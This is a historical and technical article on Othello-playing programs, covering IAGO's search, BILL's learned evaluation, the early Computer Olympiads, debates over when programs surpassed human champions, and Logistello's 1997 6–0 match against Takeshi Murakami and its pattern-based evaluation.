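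A player normally makes 30 moves but has to make more if the opponent passes. In several games at Santa Cruz, IAGO used 28 of its 30 minutes, and Rosenbloom had to lower some of the fractions by hand to leave time for extra moves.

IAGO began searching one ply deeper only if it estimated that it had time to examine at least three moves at the new depth, or all of its moves if it had fewer than three. It stopped early if examining the next move would take it past 1.3 times the time allotted for the turn. Stopping partway did no harm, even after only one move, because IAGO examined the best move from the previous search first.

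### Solving the endgame

With about 15 moves left, IAGO could usually work out for certain whether each of its moves would win, draw or lose. With about 13 left, it could also work out the final scores and choose the move that led to the best one. Searching only for the winner is quicker, partly because a narrow win is as good as a large one, so the order in which the program examines moves matters less.

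Both kinds of search also went deeper than an ordinary search in the same time, because IAGO no longer needed its slow formula. Rosenbloom found that after a search of n plies, an ordinary search of n + 1 plies would take about as long as a search of n + 5 plies for the exact score or n + 7 plies for the winner.

IAGO used these figures to decide when to switch. If it had just finished an eight-ply search with 13 moves left, it searched directly for the exact score. With 15 moves left, it could search to the end only if it looked for just the winner, so it checked whether it had time for two more ordinary searches followed by a search for the exact score. If not, it searched only for the winner. The exact score was worth waiting for because some tournaments broke ties by total disc difference, which also affected American ratings.

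### The faults Rosenbloom found

Rosenbloom considered the separate scoring of edges one of the program's main remaining weaknesses. The X-square correction compared two neighbouring edges, but only when there was a disc on the X-square. He made up a position to show what could go wrong when the X-square was empty. IAGO gives White a high score because White is certain to get the corner at a1, which is good for White on the left edge, and no other edge promises Black a corner. But the position is really about even. White's apparent advantage lasts only until White takes a1, after which Black will almost certainly win the other three sides.

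IAGO could avoid such mistakes only if its search reached their bad consequences. Rosenbloom suggested using a small extra search to check whether a corner was worth taking, as the program already did for X-squares, and adding values to the table for edges whose corner was a liability.

The mobility count did not distinguish safe moves from ones that lost a corner, as IAGO's game against Aldaron had shown. Searching beyond every move would have separated the good from the bad, but would have taken far too long in thousands of positions each turn. Aldaron divided the squares in advance into acceptable and unacceptable. Rosenbloom planned to keep his count and add a second that left out moves that immediately gave up a corner.

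IAGO also had no opening book, so it had to work out its first moves during every game. Rosenbloom could not tell how much this weakened its play. IAGO fell behind early in its official game against Aldaron, then won the rematch comfortably after the two programs swapped colours, which also led to a different opening. Either change could explain the result. Over its ten games at Santa Cruz, IAGO averaged 48 discs as Black and 41 as White, but it played only four games as Black, and its opponents varied in strength. Rosenbloom thought the best way to build a book was to have IAGO analyse openings in advance, when it could take as long as it needed.

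Rosenbloom set the weights in the formula partly by guesswork. He began with his own and others' opinions about the importance of each part, made a limited number of variations, had the resulting versions play each other and kept the winner. Engel's *Learning a Reversi Board Evaluator with Minimax* contrasts this with later programs, whose evaluation functions were trained on records of games. Games between versions of IAGO could show which weights worked best against IAGO, but not which would work best against a player like Inoue, because every version had the same blind spots.

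Leouski (1995), in *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello*, also criticises IAGO's use of a simple weighted sum, which assumes that each part has the same value whatever the others are. Rosenbloom had already found that this was untrue when he tried the less greedy edge table, because discs on the edge affected how many potential moves IAGO could use. Leouski also objects that IAGO had one function for the whole game, when different stages call for different strategies. The two weights that changed with the move number only partly solved this, and they too were set by hand, whereas BILL later learned from thousands of finished games how to combine the parts at each stage.

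## The case that BILL had passed human players before 1990

BILL is the main reason to think that Othello programs overtook the best human players in the 1980s. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan of Carnegie Mellon, who wrote the program, described it in a university report in 1986. That December, Lee wrote in the Usenet discussion *Othello Game in C with Lookahead* that the best Othello programs were "probably better than the best humans".

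Lee was hardly neutral, since one of the best programs was his own, but he did not think that programs in general had passed people. He knew extremely good players who could beat all but the top three or four programs. He himself had even beaten several programs that accounted for edges and mobility, although he said he was not close to being an average tournament player.

The argument for BILL is that it was much stronger than IAGO, which Cerf had already judged equal to the champions, and that it beat Brian Rose, the highest-rated American player, 56 discs to 8.

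### Looking up patterns instead of working them out

IAGO had a precomputed table for edges but counted legal moves during the game. BILL measured slightly more features (properties of a position, such as mobility) and used precomputed tables much more widely. According to Leouski, the tables let BILL recognise hundreds of thousands of patterns in constant time, meaning that a lookup takes the same time however complicated the pattern is.

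A program can look up the value of a line of squares in a table by turning the line into a number. An empty square has the digit 0, a black disc 1 and a white disc 2. The program multiplies the first square's digit by 1, the second's by 3, the third's by 9 and so on, then adds the results. An edge with a black disc on b1, a white disc on c1 and nothing else has the number 1 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 21, so its value is in entry 21. If White plays a1 and turns over b1, the number rises by 2 for the new disc and 3 for the captured one, and the program reads entry 26 without examining the rest of the edge.

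BILL's edge table, like Norvig's later one, also covered the two X-squares beside each edge, so it could score a disc on an X-square together with the edge the disc endangered.

Tables can also speed up move counting. Every capture runs along a row, column or diagonal, and the board has 38 such lines with at least three squares, the fewest a capture needs. For every possible arrangement of discs on a line, a program can store in advance which moves would capture something. During the game it looks up the 38 lines and combines the results, counting a move only once if it captures in several directions.

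### Learning from 3,000 games

Lee and Mahajan had BILL learn how to combine its features instead of setting the weights by hand. Their 1988 paper, *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning*, describes the method. Jay Scott's web page *the strong learning othello programs* lists BILL as the first strong learning Othello program.

Lee and Mahajan took 3,000 games from an earlier version of BILL. They labelled each position a win if the player to move went on to win the game and a loss if that player lost, so nobody had to judge the positions individually.

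BILL learned a separate evaluation function for each move from the 25th to the 48th, 24 in all. Each game provides one position per move, so 3,000 games provide about 3,000 positions for each function. These moves cover most of the positions that BILL needed to score, because an eight-ply search after move 17 reaches move 25, and by about move 48 the program could usually solve the rest of the game exactly.

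For each stage, the method calculates the average value of every feature and the covariance of the features, separately for won and lost positions. The covariance describes how widely each feature varies and how much the features rise and fall together. The method assumes that the features follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each group.

A new position then gets its score from how typical its features are of each group. If wins and losses are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

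```
                                 density among wins
  chance of winning  =  -----------------------------------------
                        density among wins + density among losses
```

The density is the height of the bell curve at the position's feature values. Buro, in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995), writes out the full calculation, which is equivalent to this:

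```
  chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(-f))

  f = ½ (D_loss - D_win) + ½ log( |S_loss| / |S_win| )

  D = (x - m) S⁻¹ (x - m)ᵀ    for each group
```

Here x is the list of the position's feature values, m is the list of a group's average feature values, and S is the group's table of covariances. The determinant |S| measures how spread out the group is. D is the squared distance of the position from the group's average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. With a single feature, D is the square of the number of standard deviations between the position and the average.

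Suppose mobility averages +100 in won positions and −100 in lost ones, with a standard deviation of 200 in both. A position with mobility +150 is 0.25 standard deviations from the average win and 1.25 from the average loss, so D is 0.0625 for wins and 1.5625 for losses. The two groups are equally spread out, so the logarithm is zero and f is half the difference between the two values of D, or 0.75. The chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)), or about 68%.

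A score of this kind means the same thing throughout the game, so a 60% chance of winning at move 30 is as good as a 60% chance at move 40. Buro points out that this matters when a program compares positions from different stages, for example because it has searched some lines further than others. The method also suits games that have only wins, draws and losses, with no margin of victory to predict.

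### When two features overlap

The covariances stop the program from counting the same advantage twice. Suppose current and potential mobility are each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in both wins and losses. Suppose also that current mobility averages +0.5 in wins and −0.5 in losses, while potential mobility averages +0.4 and −0.4. Each is a good sign on its own, and a programmer who tested them one at a time might reasonably give them weights of 1 and 0.8.

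But if current and potential mobility also have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, because players with many moves now usually have many possible moves later, the formula gives current mobility a weight of 1 and potential mobility a weight of zero. A player whose current mobility is 0.5 above average will typically have potential mobility 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 above average, which is exactly the figure for wins. Potential mobility therefore adds no information about who will win once the program knows current mobility.

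The two sets of weights can lead to different moves:

| Position | Current mobility | Potential mobility | Hand-set total | Learned f | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 62% |

The hand-set weights favour B because they count the overlap twice, but A offers the better chance of winning. A programmer could have chosen weights of 1 and 0 only by measuring the overlap, which BILL's method does for every pair of features at every stage.

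In this example the two groups have the same covariances, so the formula reduces to a weighted sum. When the covariances differ, f is quadratic because it also includes squares and products of the features. How much one feature is worth can then depend on another, as Rosenbloom had found with IAGO's edges and potential mobility. Leouski notes that BILL considered these relationships only between pairs of features and that more complicated ones might exist.

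Lee and Mahajan also claimed that their method could recover from erroneous features. A hand-tuned program plays worse if its author gives such a feature a large weight, but a learning program can discover from the games that the feature does little to separate wins from losses.

The method still depends on the quality of the games. If a player reaches a winning position at move 25 and blunders at move 40, the position at move 25 gets the wrong label. Buro found the method less reliable for earlier positions, because there is more time for a mistake to change the result.

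### A later test of the quadratic formula

Lee and Mahajan took BILL's success as a sign that a quadratic formula was better than a weighted sum. Buro tested this with three versions of Logistello, one using BILL's quadratic formula and two using weighted sums learned by different methods. The versions played each of 100 nearly even opening positions twice, swapping colours, with 30 minutes per player.

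Both weighted sums beat the quadratic formula. The better one won 116 games, drew 15 and lost 69, and the other won 112, drew 15 and lost 73. They won partly because the quadratic version searched about 20% more slowly. When Buro gave the quadratic version 38 minutes, enough to examine as many positions as its opponents, it lost to the better weighted sum by 93 to 74, with 33 draws, and beat the other by 86 to 84, with 30 draws. Neither of these two results was statistically significant by the test he used.

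The quadratic formula took longer to calculate and did not judge positions any better. BILL's learning could still have been useful, because the two weighted sums also learned from labelled games and allowed for overlap between features. The improvement over hand-set weights may have come mainly from those parts of the method. The quadratic formula may also have been more useful with BILL's features than with Logistello's own 13.

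### How much stronger than IAGO?

According to Myron Souris's summary of Othello programs as of 1992, BILL 3.0, the version from the 1990 paper *The Development of a World Class Othello Program*, searched an average of eight plies ahead in the middle game. IAGO averaged 6.3. At IAGO's effective branching factor of about 4, searching 1.7 plies further means examining about ten times as many positions.

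Like IAGO, BILL deepened its search one ply at a time and used killer tables. It also had a hash table, which stored the results for positions it had already searched. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, and BILL could then reuse the earlier result.

Zero-window search also reduced the work of searching. Once a program has found a move worth +3, it needs the exact value of the next move only if that move is better, so it first tests whether the value is above +3. This test takes less work than finding the exact value, because a single good reply by the opponent is enough to reject the move. If the value is above +3, the program searches again to find it exactly.

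BILL could usually solve the game with 13 to 15 empty squares left, which was no earlier than IAGO could. Its advantage therefore came mostly in the middle game, where IAGO had made its worst mistakes. BILL looked further ahead there and had a separate function for each move.

Leouski wrote that BILL completely surpassed IAGO. If IAGO was already about as good as Cerf in 1981, BILL should have been clearly better than Cerf. But BILL measured features similar to IAGO's, so it may have beaten IAGO by measuring them more accurately while still missing some of what IAGO missed.

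### The first Computer Olympiads

The Computer Olympiad, a set of tournaments for programs that play board and card games, began in London in August 1989. Fifteen programs entered the Othello event, and each played every other one twice. The Chessprogramming wiki's *1st Computer Olympiad* gives the full results. These were the top five:

| Place | Program | Author | Country | Points out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
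| 1 | Polygon | Alex Selby | Britain | 26 |
| 2 | Comp'Oth | François Aguillon | France | 23 |
| 3 | Badia | Marcel Van Tien | Netherlands | 19 |
| 4 | Jonathan | Brian Rose | United States | 18½ |
| 5 | Thor | Sylvain Quin | France | 17½ |

BILL did not take part in the event, so there is no direct comparison with it. A program called Iago tied for last place with seven points, but Greg Gupton wrote it, and it was probably not Rosenbloom's program.

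Programmers were also trying new ideas. Anders Kierulf of Switzerland, whose program Peer Gynt came seventh, wrote a paper on corner value, edge avoidance, access and parity for the accompanying workshop. IAGO's formula had no term for parity, and its edge table favored taking edges.

Othello events were also held at the Olympiads in London in 1990, Maastricht in 1991 and London in 1992. Othel du Nord, a French program, won in 1992, ahead of Aida from the Netherlands and Jacp'Oth, also from France. As at Santa Cruz, the programs played only one another, so even Polygon's 26 points out of 28 is not evidence of how it would have done against a human champion.

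### The game against Brian Rose

Souris writes that BILL 3.0 defeated Rose, the highest-rated American player, 56–8. The two numbers add up to 64, the number of squares on an Othello board, so this was the disc count in a single game.

The date of the game is uncertain. Souris lists the result under 1990 and cites Lee and Mahajan's paper of that year for his entry on BILL. If the score comes from the paper, the game probably took place in 1989 or earlier, since journal articles usually take months to appear. Souris does not give the time limits or say whether this was a tournament game or the only game they played. A tournament win would be better evidence than a casual win or the best result from several games.

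Rose, who later became world champion, was a serious opponent. His own program came fourth at the 1989 Olympiad, so he understood how programs played. If he had written it before he played BILL, he was probably better prepared than most people to look for weaknesses.

The margin is less impressive than it would be in many other games. A player who has run out of safe moves can lose most of the board late in the game, as The Moor did against IAGO. BILL could also solve the last 13 or so moves exactly, so a winning position could easily become a very large win. The score suggests that Rose was badly beaten in this game, but it is weak evidence of how often he would lose.

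One win proves little, as another American player's estimates help to show. Arnold Kling was one of the country's best players in the 1980s. Writing on the economics website Econlib in 2011, he guessed that at his peak he had found the correct move 65% of the time, and the world champion of the time 75%. He thought he would have been lucky to win five games out of 100 against the champion.

Kling's own model gives him a better chance than that. He assumed that each player makes 30 moves and that whoever plays more of them correctly wins. If each move is independent, the weaker player wins about 16 games out of 100 and draws another eight. So a program as far below Rose as Kling thought he was below the world champion would still beat Rose about one time in six.

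The win is only weak evidence that BILL was better than Rose, because a program that would beat him nine times out of ten is only 1.8 times as likely to win a particular game as one that would beat him half the time.

Even a clear superiority over Rose would not have put BILL ahead of the best players in the world. Kling came sixth at the 1987 international championship in Milan, behind his American teammates Rose and David Shaman. Japan sent only one of its top players, who won. Kling thought that if Japan had sent more, its players would almost surely have taken the first three places. The highest-rated American at the end of the 1980s was therefore probably weaker than several Japanese players.

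The history of checkers is a reason for caution about results like this. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on game-playing programs, Sturtevant describes how Arthur Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM advertised Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players, but he did not win the state championship until 1966. He also beat the program in a rematch in 1963. Human champions beat the program decisively in 1966, yet writers were still calling computers unbeatable at checkers in the late 1970s. In 1992, the world champion Marion Tinsley still beat a much stronger program, Chinook, by four wins to two in a 40-game match.

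Rose had much better credentials than Nealey, and BILL was much stronger at Othello than Samuel's program was at checkers. But Sturtevant says Logistello later had to overcome a similar stigma, because people considered Othello "solved" in 1980 and again in 1990.

Kling's own experience is better evidence that programs were passing strong players in the late 1980s. He could beat a program by David Parsons whenever he liked when it ran on his old computer. When he ran the same disk on a newer machine, he could not win a game. Parsons also beat him at the 1988 American championship after using the program to find good replies to Kling's usual openings, although Kling did not consider Parsons the better player.

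This evidence involves repeated games rather than one, and a program that Kling described as old-fashioned. The date is uncertain, however, because Kling could not remember whether the new computer had a 486 processor, first released in 1989, or a Pentium, first released in 1993. He may therefore have started losing in the early 1990s. He was also somewhat weaker than Rose and Shaman, and weaker still than the best Japanese players.

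A match between BILL and one of those Japanese players would have been far more informative. Hans Berliner, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, claimed in 1993 that people refused challenges. Souris knew about Cerf's verdict and the win over Rose, but wrote only that the best programs "may have reached or surpassed the best human players" by 1992.

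## The case that only the 1997 match settled it

Before August 1997, no reigning world champion had played a full match against an Othello program. The Moor had won one game against Inoue, and BILL had won one against Rose. The other evidence for the programs was their games against each other and the opinions of people such as Cerf and Lee. None of this showed how a champion would do over several games, with plenty of time and a chance to study the program beforehand.

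Just after the match, Althoefer (1997) wrote in *Othello man machine match* that several strong players had claimed until the day before it began that people were stronger than machines, provided that the conditions were fair and money was at stake. He did not name them. Those conditions mattered because a player who loses a casual game can reasonably say that he had never seen the program play or wasn't trying very hard.

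Some results also favoured the human players. *Tournament Results*, Logistello's competitive record, includes a 1994 tournament on the Internet Othello Server, where people and programs played each other online. The program Rev won with four and a half points out of five, and Logistello and a human player, Colin Springer, each scored four. Five games are too few to rank anyone, but a person could evidently still finish level with one of the best programs.

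Buro doubted the early claims for programs. While preparing for the 1997 match, he had BILL play five-minute games against different versions of Logistello on a modern PC. BILL looked eight or nine plies ahead but was only about as strong as Logistello looking three plies ahead, a level Buro called mediocre by the human standards of the time. He suggested that people had greatly overestimated the early programs, or that human players had improved a great deal in ten years. If the programs were overrated, the case that they overtook people in the 1980s would be very weak, but if human players had improved, BILL could still have been better than the champions of its day.

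### Berliner's accusation and Buro's invitation

The match grew out of an article in the May 1993 issue of Byte, in which Berliner wrote that Othello players, "sensing the potential for defeat, are refusing all computer challenges". Cerf had refused one in 1981. But Murakami was furious when a French player sent him the article. As far as he knew, nobody had invited any of the top Japanese players to play Berliner's program, and he did not believe that they would have declined out of fear.

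Murakami wrote to Berliner that he would accept a challenge from any player, "living or otherwise". Berliner tried to arrange a match, but his wife was ill and he lacked sponsors, so it never took place. In 1995 Buro, who worked at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, asked whether Murakami was still interested. They agreed to play as soon as possible.

Murakami won the world title in November 1996. Buro called a few days later to congratulate him and promised that the institute, owned by the Japanese electronics company NEC, would bring him and his wife to the United States for a match the following August.

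In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, and the Othello match became news. GameSpot's *NEC Jumps on IBM Coattails* presented it as a sequel, although Buro and Murakami had planned it months before Kasparov lost. All six of Japan's main television stations sent crews to Princeton.

Some Japanese players urged Murakami not to play. They feared that if he lost, people would decide Othello was as simple as it looked, and his new title added to their fear. Murakami shared their concern but thought nothing would damage a champion's authority more than refusing a challenge for fear of losing. He also hoped the match would make Othello better known outside Japan.

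Murakami was a suitable representative of the best human players. He was 32 and taught English at a high school in Tokyo. According to Buro's *About the players*, he came second in the 1987 All-Japan Championship, which many considered the toughest regular tournament for human players, and won it in 1996. He also reached the semi-finals of the 1988 world championship and won a second world title in 1998, the year after he lost to Logistello.

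He took up the game as a high school student in 1981, so he cannot have been a teenager in 1997. Some websites list him as much younger than he was. *Famous Othello Players and World Champions*, for example, gives his age as about 15 when he won the world championship in 1997.

### A close game against Nakajima

Four days before the match, Logistello played two games against another leading Japanese player, Tetsuya Nakajima. Nakajima had just won the Meijin tournament, one of the events through which Japanese players qualify for the world championship. The games were part of the Hall of Champions, an event at an artificial intelligence conference in Providence, Rhode Island. The two played over the Internet Othello Server, with 30 minutes each per game.

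Logistello won both games, 39–25 with White and 35–29 with Black. The second was very close, as the notes and moves in *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997) show. Logistello played from its opening book until move 29, following a line that gave neither side much advantage. A few moves later it began searching to the end of the game, leaving out moves that were probably irrelevant. Its predicted result changed several times before it found a narrow win.

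Logistello played the X-square g2 at move 33 and another, g7, at move 41. Nakajima replied by taking the corner at h1. Its X-square moves gave up safe squares to gain parity and mobility, though they would look like blunders from a beginner.

This was the closest that either Nakajima or Murakami came to beating Logistello that summer. It is a reason to be careful about saying that people had no chance, although a narrow win over one of Japan's best players, with only 30 minutes to think, was still impressive.

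### Were the conditions fair?

Althoefer thought the Princeton match met both the sceptics' demands. The prize was only $4,000, compared with $1.1 million for Kasparov's match with Deep Blue, but Murakami also had his reputation as world champion to defend in front of reporters from his own country.

Each side had two hours per game, four times as long as in Providence. The extra time let Murakami check his moves more, though it also let Logistello search further. Murakami drew lots for his colour in the first game, and the players swapped colours after every game. The match was to last the full six games even if one side won the first four, because 4–2 would be a very different result from 6–0.

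The match was played as much like a normal tournament as possible. Murakami sat at an ordinary Othello board and chose the clock. Buro sat opposite him, entered Murakami's moves into the computer, and placed and turned over the discs for Logistello. The *Match Rules* gave Murakami five extra minutes if Buro made a mistake on the board and pressed the clock before correcting it, or if anyone had to repair equipment in the playing room. Logistello's clock kept running during most technical faults.

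The institute, which employed Buro and was paying for the match, could replace the computer or even the program during a game, as long as it was Logistello's turn. That rule might have worried a suspicious opponent. But Murakami had no complaints about the conditions in his own account, even though he believed that Kasparov would have beaten Deep Blue under better conditions.

Murakami also had a much better chance to prepare than Kasparov. *Frequently asked questions about the match* points out that hundreds of Logistello's games were available and that Buro had published the program's methods. Kasparov had almost no information about Deep Blue.

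But while Murakami could learn from the older games how the program generally played, he could not rely on it to repeat its old mistakes, because Buro kept improving it before the match. In March 1997 Buro introduced a new way of calculating the program's scoring tables, which made it considerably stronger. He used the new scores to recompute the whole opening book in April and improved the tables again in July, according to the development history in *LOGISTELLO* (Buro, 2002).

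Buro did little to prepare Logistello for Murakami in particular. Chess experts had helped IBM tune Deep Blue and plan its openings, but Buro considered himself a lousy Othello player and did not dare to interfere with Logistello's choice of opening, which came from a book the program had built by playing against itself.

Logistello also did not depend on special hardware. For the match, it ran on a PC with a 233 MHz Pentium Pro processor. On a slightly slower PC of the same kind, it examined about 160,000 positions a second in the middle game, while Deep Blue examined more than 200 million. By May 1997, Buro had run Logistello at 280,000 positions a second on a DEC Alpha, a faster computer than the one used in the match.

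### The six games

Murakami studied the transcripts of Logistello's tournament games before he left for Princeton. He concluded that he had only a very slim chance of winning the match, but he hoped to win at least one game. These were the results:

| Game | Black | Logistello's discs | Murakami's discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Murakami | 48 | 16 |
| 2 | Logistello | 48 | 16 |
| 3 | Murakami | 38 | 26 |
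| 4 | Logistello | 55 | 9 |
| 5 | Murakami | 38 | 26 |
| 6 | Logistello | 37 | 27 |
| Total | | 264 | 120 |

Logistello clinched the match by winning the fourth game 55–9. Murakami wrote that he had never lost so completely to a human player. He did better in the last two games, but he lost even the sixth, his best result, by ten discs.

The fifth game shows how early Logistello could calculate a certain win. Murakami, playing Black, had just made the 35th move, h3, which left 25 squares empty. He thought he was a little behind. Logistello searched for about three minutes for any winning move, rather than the best one, and played h5, which it calculated would win by at least 34–30.

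From that point on, Murakami could not save the game as long as Logistello played accurately. His losing mistake may have been h3 or a much earlier move. The final score of 38–26 does not show that he made further mistakes, because 34–30 was only the smallest win Logistello was guaranteed.

A good position with about 24 squares left would still not have given Murakami an even chance. He would have had to make around twelve more moves, and he expected to get at least some of them wrong. He had rarely seen two people get through the last twelve moves of a game without an error. Logistello would make no mistakes from that point.

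Buro said that Logistello was never in trouble during the match. The final disc counts are not enough to confirm this, but Murakami had a similar impression. He wrote that he felt no regret, because he had done his best and would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger. He told a Washington Post reporter that he had been like the sprinter Carl Lewis competing with a motorcycle. The newspaper misheard him and printed "a car competing with a motorcycle".

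### What a 6–0 score can prove

The match is much better evidence than any earlier result. If Logistello and Murakami had been equally strong and no game was drawn, Logistello would have had a one in 64 chance of winning all six games. Logistello also won two games against Nakajima, and the chance of winning all eight games against equally strong opponents is one in 256.

The score is much less useful for judging the size of the gap. The table gives the chance of a 6–0 result for programs of different strengths, assuming that the games are independent and there are no draws:

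| Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

A program that would win 60% of its games against Murakami would have been unlikely to beat him 6–0, but one that would win 80% could easily have done so. The match shows with reasonable confidence that Logistello was better than Murakami, but not whether it would have lost to him sometimes or almost never.

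It is also possible that some other player was better than Murakami, who lost two of his 13 preliminary games and one semi-final game at the 1996 world championship. But a player would probably have needed to be far better than the reigning champion to have an even chance against Logistello, and no such player had appeared in tournaments. Logistello also beat Nakajima, a winner of a different major tournament.

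At least one other program, Hannibal, played at Logistello's level. It had won a tournament earlier in 1997 with 9½ points out of ten, while Logistello scored seven. Hannibal's results against other programs do not prove that it would have beaten Murakami, for the same reasons that IAGO's do not prove it would have beaten Cerf. But Hannibal could compete directly with a program that had now beaten a champion, which was not true of any program in 1981.

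### Did anyone expect Murakami to win?

The most serious objection to the match's importance is that informed people already knew who would win. When someone asked on Usenet whether the 6–0 score was totally unexpected, Jay Scott, who ran a website on machine learning in games, replied, "Not in the least." He would have been surprised if the champion had won even one game. Althoefer agreed entirely but still thought the match was worth playing.

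Scott estimated that the best programs were about as far ahead of the best people as Kasparov was ahead of a chess player rated 2000. Kasparov's rating was around 2800, and by the standard formula for chess ratings, a player 800 points behind scores about one point in a hundred games. A program that far ahead would win a six-game match 6–0 about 94% of the time. The 6–0 result fits Scott's estimate, but it would also be unsurprising if the lead were much smaller.

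Scott wrote this on 11 August, when he already knew the score, so the result may have seemed more obvious to him than it would have beforehand. He gave good reasons based on how programs worked, such as their ability to solve the endgame exactly from an early stage, but he did not mention any earlier matches against people.

Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, was not surprised by the score either. He replied that Othello programs had been "quite good for some time" and that their programmers had published plenty about how they worked. As an example he mentioned a paper he used in his AI course, whose title he half remembered as something like how to write a world championship Othello program. He probably meant Rosenbloom's paper on IAGO. If so, part of his confidence came from a program that had never beaten a top human player in competition.

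Opinions from before the match are more informative. Murakami expected to lose, and the Japanese players who tried to talk him out of playing evidently saw a serious risk that he would. The organisers, though, presented the question as open, writing that the result would show whether the strongest programs were better than human players. They had an interest in making the match sound exciting, but the players Althoefer mentions did believe that people were still ahead.

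Until August 1997, people disagreed about whether programs were stronger than the best human players, although most of those who knew the programs well correctly believed they were. The match settled the question, which another tournament between programs could not have done. Even so, Althoefer expected that a few people might always claim to be stronger than the machines, as some did in checkers.

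### Why 1997 is not the date of the crossing

The match took place in 1997 largely because that was when a willing champion, a strong program and a sponsor were all available. Murakami had been ready to play since 1993. If Berliner had found the money, the first serious match might have been played before Logistello had won a tournament, and nobody knows who would have won.

People who agreed that programs were ahead in 1997 disagreed about how long they had been ahead. Matthew Ginsberg, who organised the Hall of Champions, told Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level in any of the event's seven games, which included Othello. Yet Lee had written in December 1986 that the best Othello programs were probably already better than the best people. Ginsberg's remark is weak evidence against Lee, because he was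 speaking loosely about seven games and his own speciality was bridge. But the match could not show who was right, because no program from 1987 played in it.

Buro made Logistello considerably stronger in the months before the match, and he never played the earlier versions, including those of 1996, against Murakami. Judging by the six games alone, Logistello may have passed the best human players only in the spring of 1997.

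If Scott was even roughly right about the size of the gap, however, the program must have overtaken the champion earlier. In November 1996 Buro fixed a major error in the scoring tables, and the new version beat the old one 57% of the time. On the chess rating formula, that is an improvement of about 49 points. A program equal to the champion would need about sixteen improvements of that size to lead by 800 points.

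## How Logistello learned to judge positions

Logistello beat Murakami using an evaluation function with about 1.2 million weights, none of which Buro set by hand. Rosenbloom had chosen IAGO's weights partly by guesswork. BILL used Bayes' rule to learn how to combine features such as mobility, but people had defined those features. The 1997 version of Logistello had no separate measure of mobility or stability. It looked up small parts of the board in tables and added the numbers it found there.

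### True-or-false facts with weights

Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, calls his method GLEM, for generalized linear evaluation model. It starts with simple facts that are either true or false, such as "a1 is black" or "b1 is empty". Several facts joined by "and" make a configuration, for example "a1 is black, b1 is white and c1 is empty". Each configuration has a weight, and the score of a position depends on the sum of the weights of all the configurations it contains:

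```
  e(p) = g( w1 × c1(p) + w2 × c2(p) + ... + wn × cn(p) )
```

Here p is the position, e(p) is its score and n is the number of configurations. The term c1(p) is 1 if the position contains the first configuration and 0 if not, and w1 is that configuration's weight. The same notation applies to the other configurations.

The link function g converts the sum into a score and must be increasing, so that a larger sum always gives a better score. A program that predicts the chance of winning can use the same formula as BILL, g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Logistello's 1997 version used linear regression, so its score was the sum itself.

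Configurations can capture how a disc's value depends on other squares, which separate square values cannot. Norvig's table of values subtracts 20 points for a disc on b1, whatever is on a1. But a disc on b1 is dangerous beside an empty corner and completely safe beside a corner of the same colour. Buro's model treats these as two configurations, each with its own weight.

An artificial neuron also adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a function. *Michael Buro's Publication List* includes a 1999 talk titled "Is one neuron sufficient to play games at world-champion level?"

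### The patterns

The board allows far too many configurations for a program to use them all, so Buro used only those within patterns, which are fixed sets of squares. A pattern's configurations are all the possible ways to fill its squares. Each position contains exactly one configuration of each pattern, so the program needs only one lookup per pattern, however many configurations the pattern has.

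| Pattern | Squares | Copies on the board | Possible fillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of 4 | 4 | 4 | 81 |
| Diagonal of 5 | 5 | 4 | 243 |
| Diagonal of 6 | 6 | 4 | 729 |
| Diagonal of 7 | 7 | 4 | 2,187 |
| Diagonal of 8 | 8 | 2 | 6,561 |
| Second line from an edge | 8 | 4 | 6,561 |
| Third line from an edge | 8 | 4 | 6,561 |
| Fourth line from an edge | 8 | 4 | 6,561 |
| Edge with its two X-squares | 10 | 4 | 59,049 |
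| 2×5 corner | 10 | 8 | 59,049 |
| 3×3 corner | 9 | 4 | 19,683 |

The copies of a pattern share one table because the same arrangement of discs is worth the same in any corner. The 2×5 corner pattern has eight copies because it can lie along either edge at each of the four corners.

Each of the 46 lookups gives a number. The program adds a 47th for parity, which depends only on whether the whole board has an odd or even number of empty squares.

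Logistello divided the game into 13 stages by the number of discs on the board and had a separate set of tables for each stage. *A Generalized Linear Evaluation Model* (Buro, 2002) states that a new stage began every four discs. A disc on an X-square can therefore lower the evaluation of a player's position a lot early in the game and much less near the end. IAGO could change only two of its four weights during the game.

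Although the program learned the weights, Buro chose the patterns. He tried many sets and compared their accuracy and speed. Small patterns suit Othello well, partly because some areas of the board are nearly independent of the rest. In *Computer Checkers / Pattern based evaluations*, the programmer Letouzey calls an edge a "micro world" because only a move on the edge can turn over a disc there.

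### Looking up a corner

The program turns the squares into an entry number in the same way as BILL, except that Buro used 0 for a white disc, 1 for an empty square and 2 for a black disc. Suppose the top left corner looks like this:

```
     a b c
  1  B B .
  2  . W W
  3  . B W
```

Reading along the rows from a1 to c3, the digits are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0. Multiplied by 1, 3, 9 and so on, they add up to the entry number:

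```
  2×1 + 2×3 + 1×9 + 1×27 + 0×81 + 0×243
      + 1×729 + 2×2187 + 0×6561  =  5147
```

The weight for this corner is therefore in entry 5147 of the table's 19,683. The program turns or mirrors the other three corners to match this one and looks them up in the same table. The weights below are invented, and they represent discs in Black's favour:

| Corner | Contents | Entry | Invented weight |
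|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | As above | 5147 | +4.1 |
| Top right | Empty | 9841 | 0.0 |
| Bottom left | White disc on the X-square, the rest empty | 9760 | +1.6 |
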